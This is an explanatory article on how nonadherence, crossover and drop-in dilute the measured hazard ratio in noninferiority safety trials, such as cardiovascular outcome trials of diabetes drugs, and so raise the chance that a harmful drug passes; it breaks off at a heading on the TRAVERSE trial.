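# Why poor trial conduct makes a drug look safe in noninferiority trials

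## What a safety trial must exclude before a drug passes

A noninferiority trial tests whether one treatment is worse than another, or worse than no treatment, by more than a fixed amount. In a safety trial, the outcome is a harm, such as heart attacks among people who take a diabetes drug, and the fixed amount is the largest increase in risk that regulators will tolerate. Trials use this design because showing that a drug adds no risk at all would take an infinite number of patients. A trial can show only that any added risk is probably smaller than a stated size.

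In most experiments, careless work makes it harder to get the result the investigators hope for, but noninferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", as the statisticians Schumi and Wittes (2011) put it in *Through the looking glass*. Explaining why takes a little arithmetic, starting with how a trial measures harm.

### Randomisation and the hazard ratio

Investigators randomly assign patients to the drug or a control, which in a safety trial is often a placebo (an inert imitation of the drug) on top of ordinary care. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, disease severity and everything else, including things nobody measured. If one group then has more heart attacks, the cause is either the drug or chance.

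The investigators follow both groups and record events. In diabetes trials, the event is usually death from cardiovascular causes, a nonfatal heart attack or a nonfatal stroke, whichever happens first. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event go on to have one. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the drug group divided by the hazard in the control group. If 3 in 100 control patients and 3.9 in 100 patients on the drug have an event each year, the hazard ratio is 1.3. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Using a single ratio for the whole trial assumes that it stays about the same over time, but a drug might, for example, cause harm only in the first month.

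The hazard ratio is relative, so the number of additional patients who have an event depends on how common the event is. The planners of a trial called TECOS expected 2.5% to 3.0% of the placebo group to have an event each year, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of one class of diabetes drugs. At that rate, a hazard ratio of 1.3 means that 7.5 to 9 more patients per thousand have an event each year than on placebo.

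### The upper confidence bound

A trial's observed ratio almost never equals the true one, because one group or the other will have more events by chance. Statisticians therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true ratio. About half of the rest would lie entirely above the true ratio and half entirely below it.

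For safety, the dangerous error is a confidence interval that lies entirely below the true ratio, because the drug then looks safer than it is. With a two-sided 95% interval, the chance that the upper confidence bound falls below the true ratio is 2.5%, which is the one-sided error rate. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) keeps to this standard. It uses two-sided 95% intervals even though only one side decides the result, so the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority is 2.5%. That figure is a convention, and it accounts only for errors due to chance.

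### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary trial, called a superiority trial, aims to show that a drug works better than the control. It starts from the null hypothesis that the two work equally well, and it succeeds if the data are hard to reconcile with that hypothesis.

Suppose a company used the same logic to check for harm. A small trial collects 100 events and finds a hazard ratio of 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.78. Because the interval contains 1, the company can report that it found no statistically significant increase in risk. But the data are compatible with an increase of more than 70%. Smaller trials produce wider intervals, which make it easier to report no significant increase.

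The noninferiority design turns the starting assumption round. It takes for granted that the drug is harmful, by at least a stated amount called the margin, and the data have to overturn this. With a margin of 1.3:

- Null hypothesis: the true hazard ratio is 1.3 or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: the true hazard ratio is below 1.3.

If the upper confidence bound falls below 1.3, the investigators reject the null hypothesis and the drug passes. The 100-event trial now fails because its upper bound, 1.78, is well above that margin. Having too few events makes the drug less likely to pass, as it should when the question is safety.

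Schumi and Wittes point out that the margin is formally part of the analysis of a noninferiority trial. Planners of a superiority trial also choose a number in advance, the size of benefit they hope to find, but they use it only to decide how many patients to enrol. Changing the margin from 1.3 to 1.4 after seeing the results may therefore turn a failure into a pass even though the data are the same, which is why the European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or altering a margin afterwards.

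A drug can also pass as noninferior even though it raises the risk. For example, a very large trial with 2,500 events might find a ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.24. The drug passes because the upper bound is below 1.3, but the lower bound is above 1, so the same data show that the drug raises the risk. Schumi and Wittes describe this outcome, in which a treatment is both noninferior and inferior. The two results don't contradict each other, because passing only rules out harm as large as the margin.

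### The 1.8 and 1.3 margins for diabetes drugs

The best documented margins of this kind come from the United States. Regulators approve diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, but in the 2000s evidence accumulated that some of them might also raise the risk of heart disease. A pooled analysis of 42 trials of one of them, rosiglitazone, suggested a 43% increase in heart attacks, according to a background document that the US Food and Drug Administration prepared for its outside advisers (FDA, 2018). The agency convened an advisory committee in July 2008 and issued its recommendations that December.

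These recommendations, in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), had two stages. Before approval, the company should show that the upper bound of the two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the bound lay between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If the bound was already below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary. *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs* (Taylor and Leslie, 2018) describes the two stages as excluding an 80% increase in risk first and a 30% increase later. The looser first bound let a drug reach patients sooner, on fewer events, while a smaller increase in risk had not yet been ruled out.

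The FDA also considered the estimated ratio. It wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even with an upper bound under 1.8. With about 460 events, an estimate of 1.5 would have an interval from 1.25 to 1.8, which would nearly rule out an 80% increase in risk while firmly establishing a smaller one.

The guidance was advisory, and the FDA has since withdrawn it. In its withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2020), the agency explained that none of the trials run under the guidance had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as most heart attacks), while some had found a reduction. By then the guidance's margin of 1.3 was widely used. EMPA-REG OUTCOME, a trial of the drug empagliflozin, took its margin from the guidance, according to its design paper, *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled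 cardiovascular outcome trial*. The trial was designed to test for noninferiority first and then for superiority.

### A trial with 611 events

An invented trial, simple enough to work through by hand, makes the later arguments easier to follow. It has two groups of equal size, one on the drug and one on placebo, and a margin of 1.3. Its planners want a 90% chance of passing the drug (the trial's power) if the true hazard ratio is 1, meaning the drug is harmless. They must work out how many events this requires.

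Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from zero, and because the log of the observed ratio roughly follows a bell curve across repeated trials. The natural log of 1 is 0 and that of 1.3 is 0.262, so chance variation in the log ratio must be small compared with 0.262.

The size of the luck depends on the number of events. If a group has *D* events, the log of that count has a variance of about 1/*D*. The log hazard ratio is the difference between two such logs, and the variances add. With *d* events in all, split about equally, each group has *d*/2, so the variance is 2/*d* + 2/*d* = 4/*d*. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is the square root of this:

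standard error ≈ 2/√*d*

The formula does not include the number of patients, so a trial of 5,000 people at high risk and a trial of 20,000 people at low risk are about equally informative if both end with 611 events. This is one reason the FDA recommended enrolling elderly patients and those with advanced disease or impaired kidneys.

Two requirements now fix *d*. For the drug to pass, the observed log ratio must lie at least 1.96 standard errors below 0.262, since 1.96 is the multiple that leaves 2.5% in one tail of the bell curve. For a harmless drug to pass 90% of the time, this cut-off must lie 1.28 standard errors above 0, since 1.28 leaves 10% in the tail. The two stretches together have to span the distance from 0 to 0.262:

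(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*d* = 0.262

Solving gives √*d* ≈ 24.7 and, with unrounded figures, *d* = 610.6, or 611 events. The planners of TECOS also expected a total of approximately 611, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. At a rate of 2.5% to 3.0% a year, that many events takes roughly 20,000 to 24,000 patient-years of follow-up (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year).

With 611 events, the standard error is 2/24.7, or 0.081. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.159, and 0.262 − 0.159 ≈ 0.104, the log of 1.11. So the drug passes if the observed hazard ratio is about 1.11 or lower. In a trial with equal groups and fairly rare events, the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of the event counts, so the drug passes with 321 events against 290 on placebo and fails with 322 against 289.

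A drug that truly raises the risk by 30% should produce about 345 events against 266, well over the limit for passing, but it will still pass by chance 2.5% of the time. Drugs that raise the risk less pass more often, about 17% of the time if the true ratio is 1.2 and 54% if it is 1.1. Passes at these two ratios are not errors, since both are under the margin, but they show that a pass is weak evidence against modest harm. From here on, a false pass means a pass for a drug whose true ratio is 1.3 or above.

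The same calculation gives the price of other margins.

| Margin | Events needed for 90% power if the true ratio is 1 | Highest observed ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 |
| 1.4 | 372 | 1.14 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 |

The last row matches SUSTAIN-6, which tested semaglutide before its approval. The trial had to exclude 1.8, and its plan called for at least 122 events, according to the FDA background document. The first three rows cover upper bounds of 1.2 to 1.4, the range that most of the 2008 committee thought reasonable. Excluding 1.2 takes a trial more than three times as large as excluding 1.4.

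### Where a margin comes from

In a safety comparison with placebo, the choice of a margin such as 1.3 depends on a judgement about how much added risk is tolerable, given the drug's benefits and how large a trial is feasible. The European Medicines Agency says that for safety questions such as cardiovascular risk, the margin should be justified on clinical grounds, for example as an acceptable increase in risk. Schumi and Wittes remark that investigators sometimes work out how large a trial they can afford and then justify a margin to fit, which tends to make it too wide.

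Most noninferiority trials instead test whether a new drug works about as well as an old one, which gives investigators a reference point for the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* (Oczkowski, 2014) gives the example of a new pneumonia antibiotic that patients take once a day instead of three times. Doctors might accept a cure rate up to 2 percentage points lower in exchange for the convenience. But a trial without a placebo group cannot show directly that either antibiotic works, so the investigators must rely on earlier trials of the old drug.

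Investigators base the margin on the old drug's advantage over placebo in earlier trials. In the European Medicines Agency's example, the estimated advantage is between 10 and 16 points on some scale. On the cautious estimate of 10, a new drug less than 10 points worse than the old one presumably still beats placebo. To be safer, the investigators set the margin at 4 points, which preserves at least 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the old drug's effect. This assumes that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones, which regulators call the constancy assumption. The preserved share also has to make clinical sense. Schumi and Wittes imagine a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases and a successor that prevents 48%, which parents would not want even though it keeps half the effect.

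A safety comparison with placebo doesn't need this borrowing, because the trial includes a placebo group. But if the comparison is with an active drug that itself raises the risk by 20%, a hazard ratio of 1 conceals a 20% increase over no treatment. The 2008 committee warned against comparison drugs suspected of raising the risk, including sulfonylureas, an older class of diabetes pills. Taylor and Leslie point out that RECORD, a trial of rosiglitazone, used a sulfonylurea in its comparison group.

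## Why defects in a trial favour a pass

A placebo group removes the problem of a risky comparison drug, but it doesn't protect against careless conduct. In the 611-event trial, a drug with a true hazard ratio of 1.3 has a 2.5% chance of passing, assuming that the observed ratios in repeated trials would scatter around the true one. If many patients stop taking the drug, or investigators record other episodes as heart attacks, the observed ratios scatter around a lower number and the chance of passing rises above 2.5%.

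The argument has three premises:

1. Many defects in a trial shrink the difference between the groups, which statisticians call dilution.
2. The drug passes when the difference looks small enough.
3. The confidence interval allows only for chance, so it doesn't widen to reflect dilution.

If all three hold, a harmful drug passes more than 2.5% of the time, and nothing in the reported interval gives a warning.

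Dilution also occurs in superiority trials, but there it works against the company. It shrinks the estimated benefit, so the confidence interval can fail to exclude 1 and the trial can fail. The company therefore has reason to keep patients on the drug and count events properly. In a noninferiority trial, where the company only has to show that the drug does no great harm, the same effort makes a harmful drug more likely to fail.

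### The false-pass rate under dilution

Suppose 3 in 100 patients on placebo have an event each year, compared with 3.9 in 100 patients who take the drug. If 30% of the drug group never take it, they keep the placebo risk, and the rate for the whole group falls to 3.63 in 100. The ratio of the drug group's rate to the placebo group's falls from 1.3 to 1.21. The measured excess risk is 30% smaller, although the drug is just as harmful to the people who take it.

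The table shows how this affects the 611-event trial, which has a margin of 1.3, if the drug's true ratio is exactly 1.3 and if the drug instead raises the risk by 50%.

| Share of excess risk lost | Expected ratio (true ratio 1.3) | Chance of a false pass | Expected ratio (true ratio 1.5) | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 2.5% | 1.50 | 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 8% | 1.40 | 0.2% |
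| 30% | 1.21 | 14% | 1.35 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.15 | 33% | 1.25 | 7% |
| 60% | 1.12 | 45% | 1.20 | 17% |

This calculation uses the same method that gave the 2.5%. The drug passes if the log of the observed ratio is below 0.104. When half the excess risk disappears, the observed log ratio scatters around 0.140, the log of 1.15, with the same standard error of 0.081. The cut-off is 0.44 standard errors below that centre, so the drug has a 33% chance of passing, assuming the scatter follows a bell curve.

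Without dilution, chance would have to move 24 events from one group to the other (from 345 against 266 to 321 against 290) for the drug to pass. If dilution removes half the excess, the expected count is 327 against 284, and a shift of six events is enough.

If the observed counts matched these expected counts exactly, the interval would run from 1.11 to 1.52 in the undiluted trial and from 0.98 to 1.35 in the diluted one. In both, the upper bound is about 1.37 times the lower bound, because the width depends on the number of events and both trials have 611. A reader who saw only the second interval therefore could not tell whether it came from a well-run trial of a mildly harmful drug or a badly run trial of a more harmful one.

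Dilution doesn't change how often a harmless drug passes (90% of the time), because there is no difference to shrink. It therefore makes a pass less informative. In the well-run trial, a harmless drug is 36 times as likely to pass as one that raises the risk by 30% (90% against 2.5%). When dilution halves the excess risk seen in the trial, the harmless drug is less than three times as likely to pass.

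### A diluted trial is not like a small one

Having too few events, by contrast, makes a pass less likely. At 300 events, the observed ratio has to be about 1.04 or lower for a pass. A harmless drug passes only 62% of the time, while a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 still passes 2.5% of the time. The small trial therefore hurts the company, which can fix the problem by enrolling more patients.

When dilution is present, a larger trial is more likely to pass a drug falsely. If the true ratio is 1.3 and half the excess risk is lost, the false-pass rate is 18% at 300 events, 33% at 611, 57% at 1,222 and 86% at 2,444. A larger trial estimates its ratio more precisely, but dilution has lowered that ratio to 1.15, which is below the margin of 1.3. In a large enough trial, any dilution would let the drug pass almost every time.

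To compensate with a tighter margin, the planners would need to know the extent of dilution in advance. Nobody does, and it is hard to measure afterwards. The European Medicines Agency says that the size of the bias is generally unknown and often impossible to quantify with enough certainty. If the planners did know that half the excess would disappear, they could bring the false-pass rate back to 2.5% by setting the margin at 1.15, but the trial would then need about 2,150 events instead of 611 for the same power.

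### Assay sensitivity and the FDA on "sloppiness"

A diluted trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to "distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". The term comes from ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups that regulators and the drug industry wrote together. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, quotes the guideline's definition.

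A malaria trial can fail to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one even when everyone follows the protocol. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that adults in areas where malaria is common often recover without effective treatment. A trial in such adults could therefore find excellent results for a medicine that fails many children, and almost any pill would look noninferior.

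The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives three grounds for believing that a trial has assay sensitivity: earlier trials in which the old drug reliably beat placebo, a close resemblance between those trials and the new one, and the quality of the new trial. The FDA warns that "sloppiness" in design or conduct is especially harmful in noninferiority trials because it biases them toward the alternative hypothesis, and so toward a pass. Its examples include loosely applied entry criteria, patients who don't take the treatment, other medicines with overlapping effects, poor measurement, mistakes in delivering the assigned treatment, high dropout and poor follow-up. It adds that investigators usually cannot adjust for poor quality afterward.

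Under FDA regulations in place since 1985, before the guidance was issued, a company that uses a trial to show that two drugs are similar should assess in its report whether the trial could have detected a difference. The stated reason is that two drugs can look similar because both work or because neither does.

All of this concerns effectiveness. The FDA states in the introduction to its 2016 guidance that it makes no recommendations there on noninferiority designs for evaluating a drug's safety, so the "sloppiness" passage is not official advice for a trial like the one with 611 events. The agency's more recent draft guidance on cancer drugs does ask companies to plan in advance how they will check whether a drug shortens survival. But according to Pink Sheet's *Plan ahead to rule out harm when survival not the endpoint*, the draft sets no explicit threshold like the one the agency once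 set for diabetes drugs. The European Medicines Agency's draft is the clearer authority here, because it lists noninferior safety among the objectives it covers and warns that a lack of assay sensitivity raises the probability of a false claim of noninferiority.

The same reasoning applies to safety, because the arithmetic is the same whether the groups differ in cures or in heart attacks. With a placebo group, historical evidence of assay sensitivity matters less and trial quality matters more. But a safety trial has no easy internal check on its quality. In an effectiveness trial with three groups (new drug, old drug and placebo), investigators can see whether the old drug beat placebo, and so whether the trial could detect a known effect. The equivalent for heart attacks would be a third group taking a drug already known to cause them, which would be unethical.

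Safety trials against placebo also avoid "biocreep", an error that can build up over successive trials against an established drug. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the new standard, the next drug only has to be not much worse than that one. A placebo stays the same from one trial to the next, so errors don't build up in this way. Mo and colleagues simulated four successive trials of new treatments that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. When every patient took the assigned treatment, the first new treatment had a 2% chance of becoming the new standard. When 30% of each group switched to the other group's treatment, even the fourth, which was 40% less effective than the original, had a 7% chance.

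### Defects that push the other way

The weakest premise is that defects shrink the difference, because some enlarge it. Doctors who know which patients are taking a suspect drug may look harder for heart attacks in that group, which would raise the ratio and make the drug more likely to fail. Patients who stop taking the new drug may switch to something more dangerous, and an analysis by assigned group would count that harm against the new drug.

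Mo and colleagues summarise simulations of 18 patterns in which patients depart from their assigned treatment. The patterns differed in which group departed, what the patients took instead, and whether their reasons for departing also affected the outcome. The new treatment was 10 percentage points worse than the control, exactly the margin, so a trial with perfect adherence would wrongly pass it 2.5% of the time. When the analysis kept every patient in the assigned group, the false-pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 patterns. It fell in the other three, where only patients on the new treatment departed and they took something worse than either trial treatment.

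The researchers chose which 18 scenarios to simulate, so the figure of 15 out of 18 doesn't show how often each scenario happens in real trials. The same article's survey of published trials gives some idea. Of 95 trials that reported how patients departed from their treatment, 55 had patients who crossed over to the other group's treatment. In the simulations, every crossover pattern raised the false-pass rate under this analysis.

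Errors that affect both groups equally can still shrink the difference between them. If 10% of each group takes the other group's treatment, the drug and placebo groups become more alike, and the difference shrinks by about a fifth. For crossover at this rate, Mo and colleagues give a false-pass rate of 8% to 10%, close to the 8% in the table above for a loss of 20%. The European Medicines Agency warns that even unsystematic deficiencies can bias the estimate.

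The claim that the interval does not reflect carelessness also has exceptions. In a trial that measures something on a scale, such as blood pressure, random measurement errors make the readings more variable, which widens the interval and makes it harder for the drug to pass. When the outcome is an event and the interval's width depends on the number of events, this protection is mostly missing. Missing some events at random in both groups lowers the number and widens the interval, but adding false events raises the number, which narrows the interval while the ratio moves toward 1.

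Dilution also matters less when the drug is better than the control. The European Medicines Agency notes that a pull toward similarity is then conservative, meaning that it works against the company's claim. Suppose a drug truly lowers the risk by 20% and dilution halves that benefit, moving the expected ratio from 0.8 to 0.9. In the 611-event trial, the drug still passes as noninferior more than 99% of the time, but the chance of showing that it beats placebo falls from 79% to 26%. The company may lose a claim of benefit, but patients are not exposed to a hidden harm.

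If the drug is even slightly worse than the control, bias toward similarity favours the drug. Nobody knows at the planning stage whether the drug is worse. The European Medicines Agency therefore expects investigators to choose their statistical methods on the assumption that it is, unless they can justify another assumption, because the risk of a false claim is typically larger in that case.

One could still object to the word "false". As Mo and colleagues explain, comparing patients by assigned group measures the effect of assigning a treatment, which can differ from the effect of taking it. If patients in ordinary practice stop taking the drug as often as patients in the trial did, 1.15 may be a fair estimate of what happens when doctors prescribe it. But a patient who takes it consistently for years faces a ratio of 1.3, and that patient matters most when the question is about harm.

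Noninferiority trials are designed so that a small difference between the groups produces a pass, but the European Medicines Agency says that a pass doesn't automatically lead to a favourable decision, because regulators also weigh the trial's strengths and weaknesses. It asks companies to compare how often patients in each group stopped treatment or had missing data. A reviewer who sees that half the drug group stopped early has grounds to discount the result, but in a badly run trial the investigators may not have recorded this accurately.

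### How often trials claim noninferiority

If defects favour a pass, we might expect published noninferiority trials to pass suspiciously often, and most do pass. Mo and colleagues searched five leading medical journals from January 2017 to May 2019 and found 100 trials designed to show noninferiority, of which 86 claimed it. *Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 reports from 2010 to May 2015, of which 132 (79%) claimed noninferiority. *Some issues for the evaluation of noninferiority trials*, a checklist for readers, cites two more reviews, which found success in 145 of 175 comparisons (83%) and 209 of 232 (90%).

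Dilution could explain part of this, because nonadherence is common. In the survey by Mo and colleagues, 83 trials reported how many patients kept to the protocol, and 82 of them had some who did not. The median gap between the number of patients randomised and the number who followed the protocol was 9%, and 38 of the 100 trials reported that more than 10% of patients had not adhered.

But well-run trials of good treatments would also produce these pass rates, since planners usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%. In the review by Rehal and colleagues, 36% of trials aimed for 80% and 39% for 90%. If every new treatment were exactly as good as the old one and every trial were run without mistakes, between 80% and 90% of such trials should pass, and the pass rates in the four surveys range from 79% to 90%. Companies also tend to run large trials only on treatments that did well in smaller ones,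 so it would be strange if most of these treatments were much worse than the old ones.

Unpublished failures would raise the rate too. Rehal and colleagues note that more than 70% of published superiority trials claim superiority. Dilution makes superiority harder to show, so something else must explain that figure, and selective publication is an obvious candidate. Generous margins would also raise the rate of noninferiority claims. In the same review, 90 of the 168 reports made no attempt to justify the margin, and almost any drug will pass if the margin is wide enough, however well the investigators run the trial.

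Rehal and colleagues expected poorly reported trials to claim noninferiority more often, but the most poorly reported trials claimed it least often, a result they call "somewhat reassuring". They graded each report on whether it justified the margin, gave at least two analyses and used a confidence interval that matched its stated error rate. Of the 29 reports that met none of these criteria, 18 (62%) claimed noninferiority, compared with 48 of 60 (80%) that met one, 55 of 64 (86%) that met two and 11 of 15 (73%) that met all three.

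It is weak evidence against the argument, though, because the grades measure reporting, and a trial can report its margin and analyses fully even if half its patients stop the drug. The grades also depend on what a journal prints. Of 61 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes trial protocols, 19 justified the margin in the article itself, and 39 did so in either the article or the protocol. A fairer test would compare pass rates between trials with high and low adherence, for similar treatments and margins.

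The diabetes safety trials could have failed to find an increased risk either because the drugs were safe or because the trials were too diluted to detect one. Dilution cannot create a benefit, so the trials that found a reduction in risk must have had enough assay sensitivity to detect a real difference between the drug and placebo. The trials that found neither harm nor benefit lack this evidence of sensitivity, so confidence in their passes depends on how well patients kept taking the drug and how carefully the investigators followed them.

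## Patients who stop the drug or take another one

In trials that run for years, many patients stop taking their assigned treatment. Some have side effects, some feel no better, and some switch to another medicine. As long as the investigators can still follow them, their heart attacks and strokes count in the group they were randomly assigned to. The measured hazard ratio therefore depends on what patients took as well as on the drug's effect.

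### The diluted ratio

A short formula connects the two. It needs three quantities:

- *h* is the true hazard ratio for a patient who takes the drug throughout, compared with one who never takes it.
- *q* is the share of the drug group's follow-up time that patients spend off the drug.
- *c* is the share of the control group's follow-up time that patients spend on it.

Suppose for now that the harm begins with the first dose and ends when the patient stops, and that neither stopping nor crossing over has anything to do with a patient's underlying risk. Set the hazard without the drug at 1. The drug group has a hazard of *h* for a share 1 − *q* of the time and 1 for the rest, which averages 1 + (1 − *q*)(*h* − 1). The control group has a hazard of *h* for a share *c* of the time, which averages 1 + *c*(*h* − 1). Dividing one by the other gives:

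measured ratio = [1 + (1 − *q*)(*h* − 1)] / [1 + *c*(*h* − 1)]

Suppose a drug raises the risk by half, from 3 events per 100 patients a year to 4.5. If the drug group spends 30% of the time off the drug, its rate falls to 4.05. If the control group spends 10% of the time on the drug, its rate rises to 3.15. The measured ratio is 4.05/3.15, or about 1.29, just under a margin of 1.3.

The drug would still usually fail the 611-event trial, because passing requires an observed ratio of about 1.11 or lower. But its chance of passing rises from 0.01% to about 3%, slightly more than the 2.5% the design allows for a drug exactly at the margin. In a much larger trial, the drug would probably pass.

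Crossover by controls moves the ratio slightly closer to 1 than stopping does. If the drug group spends 10% of its time off the drug, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.45, but if the control group spends 10% of its time on the drug, the ratio becomes 1.43. Controls must be able to get the drug or one like it, so crossover mostly affects trials of drugs already on the market, or of new drugs when an older, related drug does the same harm.

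### Harm that outlasts the drug or appears late

Real drugs rarely fit the first assumption. A drug that speeds up the narrowing of arteries may leave patients with some of the excess risk long after they stop taking it, in which case the formula overstates the dilution. If the harm takes a year or more to develop, patients who stop early never experience it, and the formula understates the dilution.

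The table shows a three-year trial in which 45% of the drug group stop at exactly 12 months. They are off the drug for 24 of the 36 months, so *q* is 30% in every row. The drug raises the hazard by 50% during the period given in the first column, no controls take it, and events are rare.

| When the drug raises the risk | Ratio if everyone keeps taking it | Ratio if 45% stop at 12 months | Share of excess risk lost |
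|---|---|---|---|
| From the first dose until the patient stops | 1.50 | 1.35 | 30% |
| From the first dose, with half the excess lasting after the patient stops | 1.50 | 1.43 | 15% |
| Only during the first 12 months of use | 1.17 | 1.17 | None |
| Only after 12 months of use | 1.33 | 1.18 | 45% |

The last row is the most worrying because its ratio of 1.33 is above the margin. A drug with that ratio would pass the 611-event trial about 1% of the time if every patient kept taking it, but about 21% of the time with the early stopping. The patients who stopped at 12 months were each followed for two years and so contributed events, but their data could not show a harm that starts in the second year.

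### High-risk patients who stop first

The formula also assumes that the patients who stop are typical, but they are often sicker than the rest. Sicker patients take more medicines, go into hospital more often and have doctors who are quicker to withdraw a drug under suspicion.

A drug that multiplies the hazard adds the most events among people who already have the highest risk. Suppose 30% of the drug group stop at the start, and that these patients have twice the average risk. They would have had 60% of the group's events without the drug, so the trial loses 60% of the excess risk and measures a true ratio of 1.5 as 1.20. If they had average risk, the measured ratio would be 1.35. If they had half the average risk, the trial would lose only 15% of the excess and the ratio would be 1.43.

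So *q* should be a share of the group's risk rather than of its time. Investigators can count the days off the drug, but they can only estimate the patients' risk on those days.

### Simulated crossover

The formula gives an average, but a simulation can show how often a trial reaches the wrong conclusion. The earlier false-pass figures for crossover come from a simulation in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020). They modelled a trial with 505 patients per group, based on a comparison of short and longer courses of antibiotics for pneumonia. The new treatment's failure rate was higher than the control's by exactly the margin of 10 percentage points. They lowered adherence in steps from 100% to 60% and simulated the trial 1,000 times at each level.

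A hand calculation shows why crossover by 10% of each group raised the false-pass rate to as much as 10%. If the true failure rates are 40% and 50%, this crossover changes them to 41% and 49%, so the expected difference falls from 10 points to 8. With about 500 patients per group, the standard error is roughly 3.1 points, and a trial passes if the observed difference is about 3.9 points or less, which happens about 9% of the time. The same calculation gives a false-pass rate of 5% with 5% crossover, 25% with 20% crossover and 48% with 30% crossover.

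The simulated trial measured a difference in failure rates, not a hazard ratio, but crossover affects the 611-event trial in much the same way. With 10% crossover in each direction, the formula reduces a hazard ratio of 1.3 to 1.23, and the false-pass rate is about 10%.

Crossover can occur even when a patient's new treatment isn't exactly what the other group takes. Mo and colleagues describe a trial of a new pill to help people stop smoking, with nicotine patches as the control. If a fifth of the patients on the pill develop a rash and switch to some form of nicotine replacement, their results move toward those of the control group.

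The exception is when patients leave the new treatment for one that is worse than either treatment in the trial. Suppose the failure rate is 40% on the control, 50% on the new treatment and 60% on the treatment they switch to.

- If a fifth of the new-treatment group switch to the alternative, that group's failure rate rises to 52%. The measured difference is 12 points, larger than the true 10, and the new treatment is less likely to pass.
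- If a fifth of the control group switch, its failure rate rises to 44%, and the difference shrinks to 6 points.
- If a fifth of both groups switch, the rates are 52% and 44%, and the difference is 8 points.

The exception therefore depends on patients leaving mainly from one group. This could happen if the new treatment's side effects were so bad that patients could not take anything else afterwards. In a safety trial against placebo, the equivalent would be patients switching from the study drug to an older one that causes more heart attacks. But patients who stop and take nothing return to the placebo group's risk, so stopping usually makes the drug's harm look smaller in these trials.

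If investigators know how many patients crossed over, they can reverse the formula to recover the true difference. In the example with 10% crossover, 90% of the new-treatment group and 10% of the control group take the new treatment, a gap of 80 percentage points. Dividing the measured difference of 8 by 0.8 gives the true difference of 10. Statisticians call this instrumental variable estimation, and Mo and colleagues found that it stayed unbiased even when patients' risk influenced who crossed over.

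Dividing by 0.8 also enlarges the chance error, and the number of patients needed to keep the same power rises steeply once adherence falls below 95%. The method assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. Nobody can check this assumption, but it is at least plausible in a trial where neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which treatment.

### Drop-in in the EXSCEL trial

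Patients may also keep taking the assigned treatment and add another drug that changes their risk. This drop-in can move the ratio away from one as well as toward it. If placebo patients add a protective drug more often than patients on the study drug do, the placebo group has fewer events, and the study drug looks worse than it is. If the added drug is harmful, the study drug looks better than it is.

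For example, suppose a study drug and an outside drug each raise the risk by 30%, and their effects multiply. If 30% of the placebo group and 10% of the drug group also take the outside drug, the measured risk ratio is 1.3 × 1.03/1.09, or about 1.23.

Drop-in was unequal in EXSCEL, which compared exenatide, a weekly injection for diabetes, with placebo in 14,752 patients. The investigators wanted blood sugar to be similar in both groups, so that any difference in heart attacks would come from the drug itself, and they let patients' own doctors add other treatments. Placebo patients needed more of them. Bethel, Stevens and colleagues report in *Exploring the Possible Impact of Unbalanced Open-Label Drop-In of Glucose-Lowering Medications* that 38.1% of the placebo group added a drug, compared with 28.8% of the exenatide group. The additions included insulin (13.8% against 9.4%) and SGLT-2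 inhibitors (10.3% against 8.1%), a class that includes drugs shown to reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

The hazard ratio for those three events was 0.91, which was enough for noninferiority but narrowly missed showing a benefit (P = 0.061). Bethel and colleagues adjusted for the added drugs in three ways:

- They stopped counting patients from the visit at which they added a drug. The ratio hardly changed.
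- They did the same but gave extra weight to similar patients who had not added one. If a patient had a one-in-three chance of not adding a drug, for example, that patient counted three times. The ratio fell to 0.85 (P = 0.008), and the ratio for death from any cause fell from 0.86 to 0.81.
- They corrected the event counts using the effect of each class of drug in earlier trials. Again there was no meaningful change.

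A rough calculation supports the smaller corrections. SGLT-2 inhibitors cut these events by about 14% in their own trials, and their use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the placebo group, so they would have lowered that group's event rate by only about 0.3% relative to the exenatide group's. That is far too little to move the ratio from 0.91 to 0.85. The weighted result may instead reflect differences between patients who added drugs and those who didn't, which the statistical model may have only partly captured.

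Heavier drop-in would have a larger effect. Bethel and colleagues simulated trials in which 25% or 50% of the placebo group, and nobody on exenatide, added an outside drug. When that drug was protective, the benefit of exenatide became harder to detect. If the study drug were harmful, the same imbalance would make the harm look larger, so drop-in like EXSCEL's wouldn't help a harmful drug pass. A harmful drug could falsely pass if the placebo group added an outside drug that causes the same harm.

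### The TRAVERSE trial of testosterone

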